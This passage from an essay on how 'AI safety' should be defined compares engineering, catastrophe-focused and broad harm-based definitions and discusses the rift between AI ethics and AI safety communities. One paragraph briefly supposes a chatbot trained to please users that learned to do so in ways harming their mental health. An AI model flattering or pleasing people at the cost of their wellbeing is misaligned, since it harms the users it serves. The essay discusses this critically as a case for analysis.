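"Creep" is also slightly misleading, because it suggests that one community kept widening its own term, as psychologists did with "bullying". The people who worried about superintelligence came from outside the engineering community and adopted a word it already used, for reasons that David Krueger and others still dispute. Existential risk also fits the engineers' definition better than Fearnley and Habli allow, because a disaster that killed everyone would plainly harm human health. They reply that existential risk includes the loss of people's power to shape their own future, which no engineering standard mentions. That is a fair point about part of the concept, but most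 people are more frightened by the prospect of death.

### The case for a broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini do take a side. They ask which definition it would be best to have, and they judge the candidates by two tests. A good definition should explain what existing safety research has in common, and using it should help to reduce harm. They compare three:

- **Any harm.** A project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI. This is the definition they defend.
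- **Catastrophes.** AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems.
- **Engineering.** A project belongs to AI safety if it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI.

They argue that, on the first test, the two narrower definitions separate work that belongs together. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained both. Most technical safety research uses present-day models and would be as useful against small harms as large ones. A definition based on catastrophe would exclude much of this research, or include it only when the researcher added a paragraph about the distant future. A definition based on engineering would exclude Bostrom's arguments about what goals an intelligent machine would have, since he did not reach them by engineering.

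For the second test, they imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. The first funds whichever projects would prevent the most harm. The other two choose the same way but rule out some projects in advance, so they will probably prevent less harm.

A project outside "AI safety" can still get money and attention, though this argument assumes otherwise. Fairness researchers, for example, already have their own conferences and funders. Food inspectors are not neglecting road accidents, because other people deal with those. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument is stronger where the term itself determines who is heard. Trade unions complained in 2023 that they had no proper place at a summit on "AI safety", and a broader definition would have made them harder to leave out.

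They also answer the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. Work on catastrophes would no longer get priority automatically, they say, but it would still come first if it prevented the most harm, which they suspect it would not. But nobody has a reliable way to weigh a small, disputed chance of extinction against the certainty that some job applicants are losing out unfairly now, and studying both in one field does not provide one.

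Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety leaves out work on who should have power over AI, on justice for people whom a system has already harmed, and on ways AI could make life better, because none of these is mainly about preventing harm. So AI ethics would still have subjects of its own. But they think that companies should stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that research on social and catastrophic harms should be published in the same places.

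Three cases show how much depends on the choice:

| Meaning of "AI safety" | Biased hiring software | A chatbot that harms a user's mental health | Loss of control of an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing unacceptable harm to health, property or the environment | Excluded: the applicant loses a job but suffers no injury | Included if the harm is severe, such as trauma | Included where people could die, but not where they would only lose power |
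| Preventing any harm from AI | Included | Included, even if the harm is mild | Included |
| Preventing catastrophes from future AI | Excluded | Excluded | Included |
| Applying the methods of safety engineering | Included if researchers analyse bias as a hazard | Included on the same condition | Tests of models included, philosophical arguments excluded |

*AI Safety for Everyone* does not strictly define safety, but it would also include all three. It lists built-in bias among the risks that safety research should address and treats existential risk as one important concern among many.

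The chatbot is the hardest case to fit into two separate fields. A fairness specialist might ask whether it does more harm to poor or isolated users. An alignment researcher would notice that its developers had trained it to please people and that it had learned to do so in ways that harmed them. An engineer would want to know how many users were harmed and what level of harm was acceptable. The eight American states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 did not have to decide which specialist's field the problem belonged to.

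### Why the two sides dislike each other

In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently started working on safety at OpenAI, told an audience that until lately he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", and he compared them to the rival liberation fronts in a Monty Python film, which hate each other more than they hate the Romans.

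Häggström, who tells this story, thinks Aaronson exaggerated but was not entirely wrong. He finds the hostility strange as well as sad, because both groups want AI to be good for people. The line between their subjects was never sharp, and language models have blurred it further. He would also like to drop the labels "near-term" and "long-term". It makes little sense to call something long-term if it may happen this decade. By 2024 many forecasters expected the decisive advances within ten years, and the forecasts of 2026 make the label seem even less apt.

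Competition for attention explains some of the ill feeling, but Häggström thinks factual disagreement over whether AI could destroy or overpower humanity may matter more. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, has called the danger "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Häggström grants that if she is right, there is a strong case for spending the money on something else. If she is wrong, telling people to stop talking about the danger is a serious mistake.

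He complains that ethicists who dismiss the danger rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it, and that their explanations tend to be poor when they do. He then looks for psychological reasons for their position, which is risky because people on the other side can do the same to him, drawing on Ahmed's study of the safety network. Some critics do offer arguments, as Gebru and Torres did against building machines with no defined purpose.

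Still, he is right that much of the quarrel over words comes from disagreement about the factual question. Whittaker and Häggström could accept the same definition of safety, publish in the same journals and write a paper together on biased hiring software. They would still disagree about whether people might one day lose control of a machine, and so about how much time the field should spend on that possibility.
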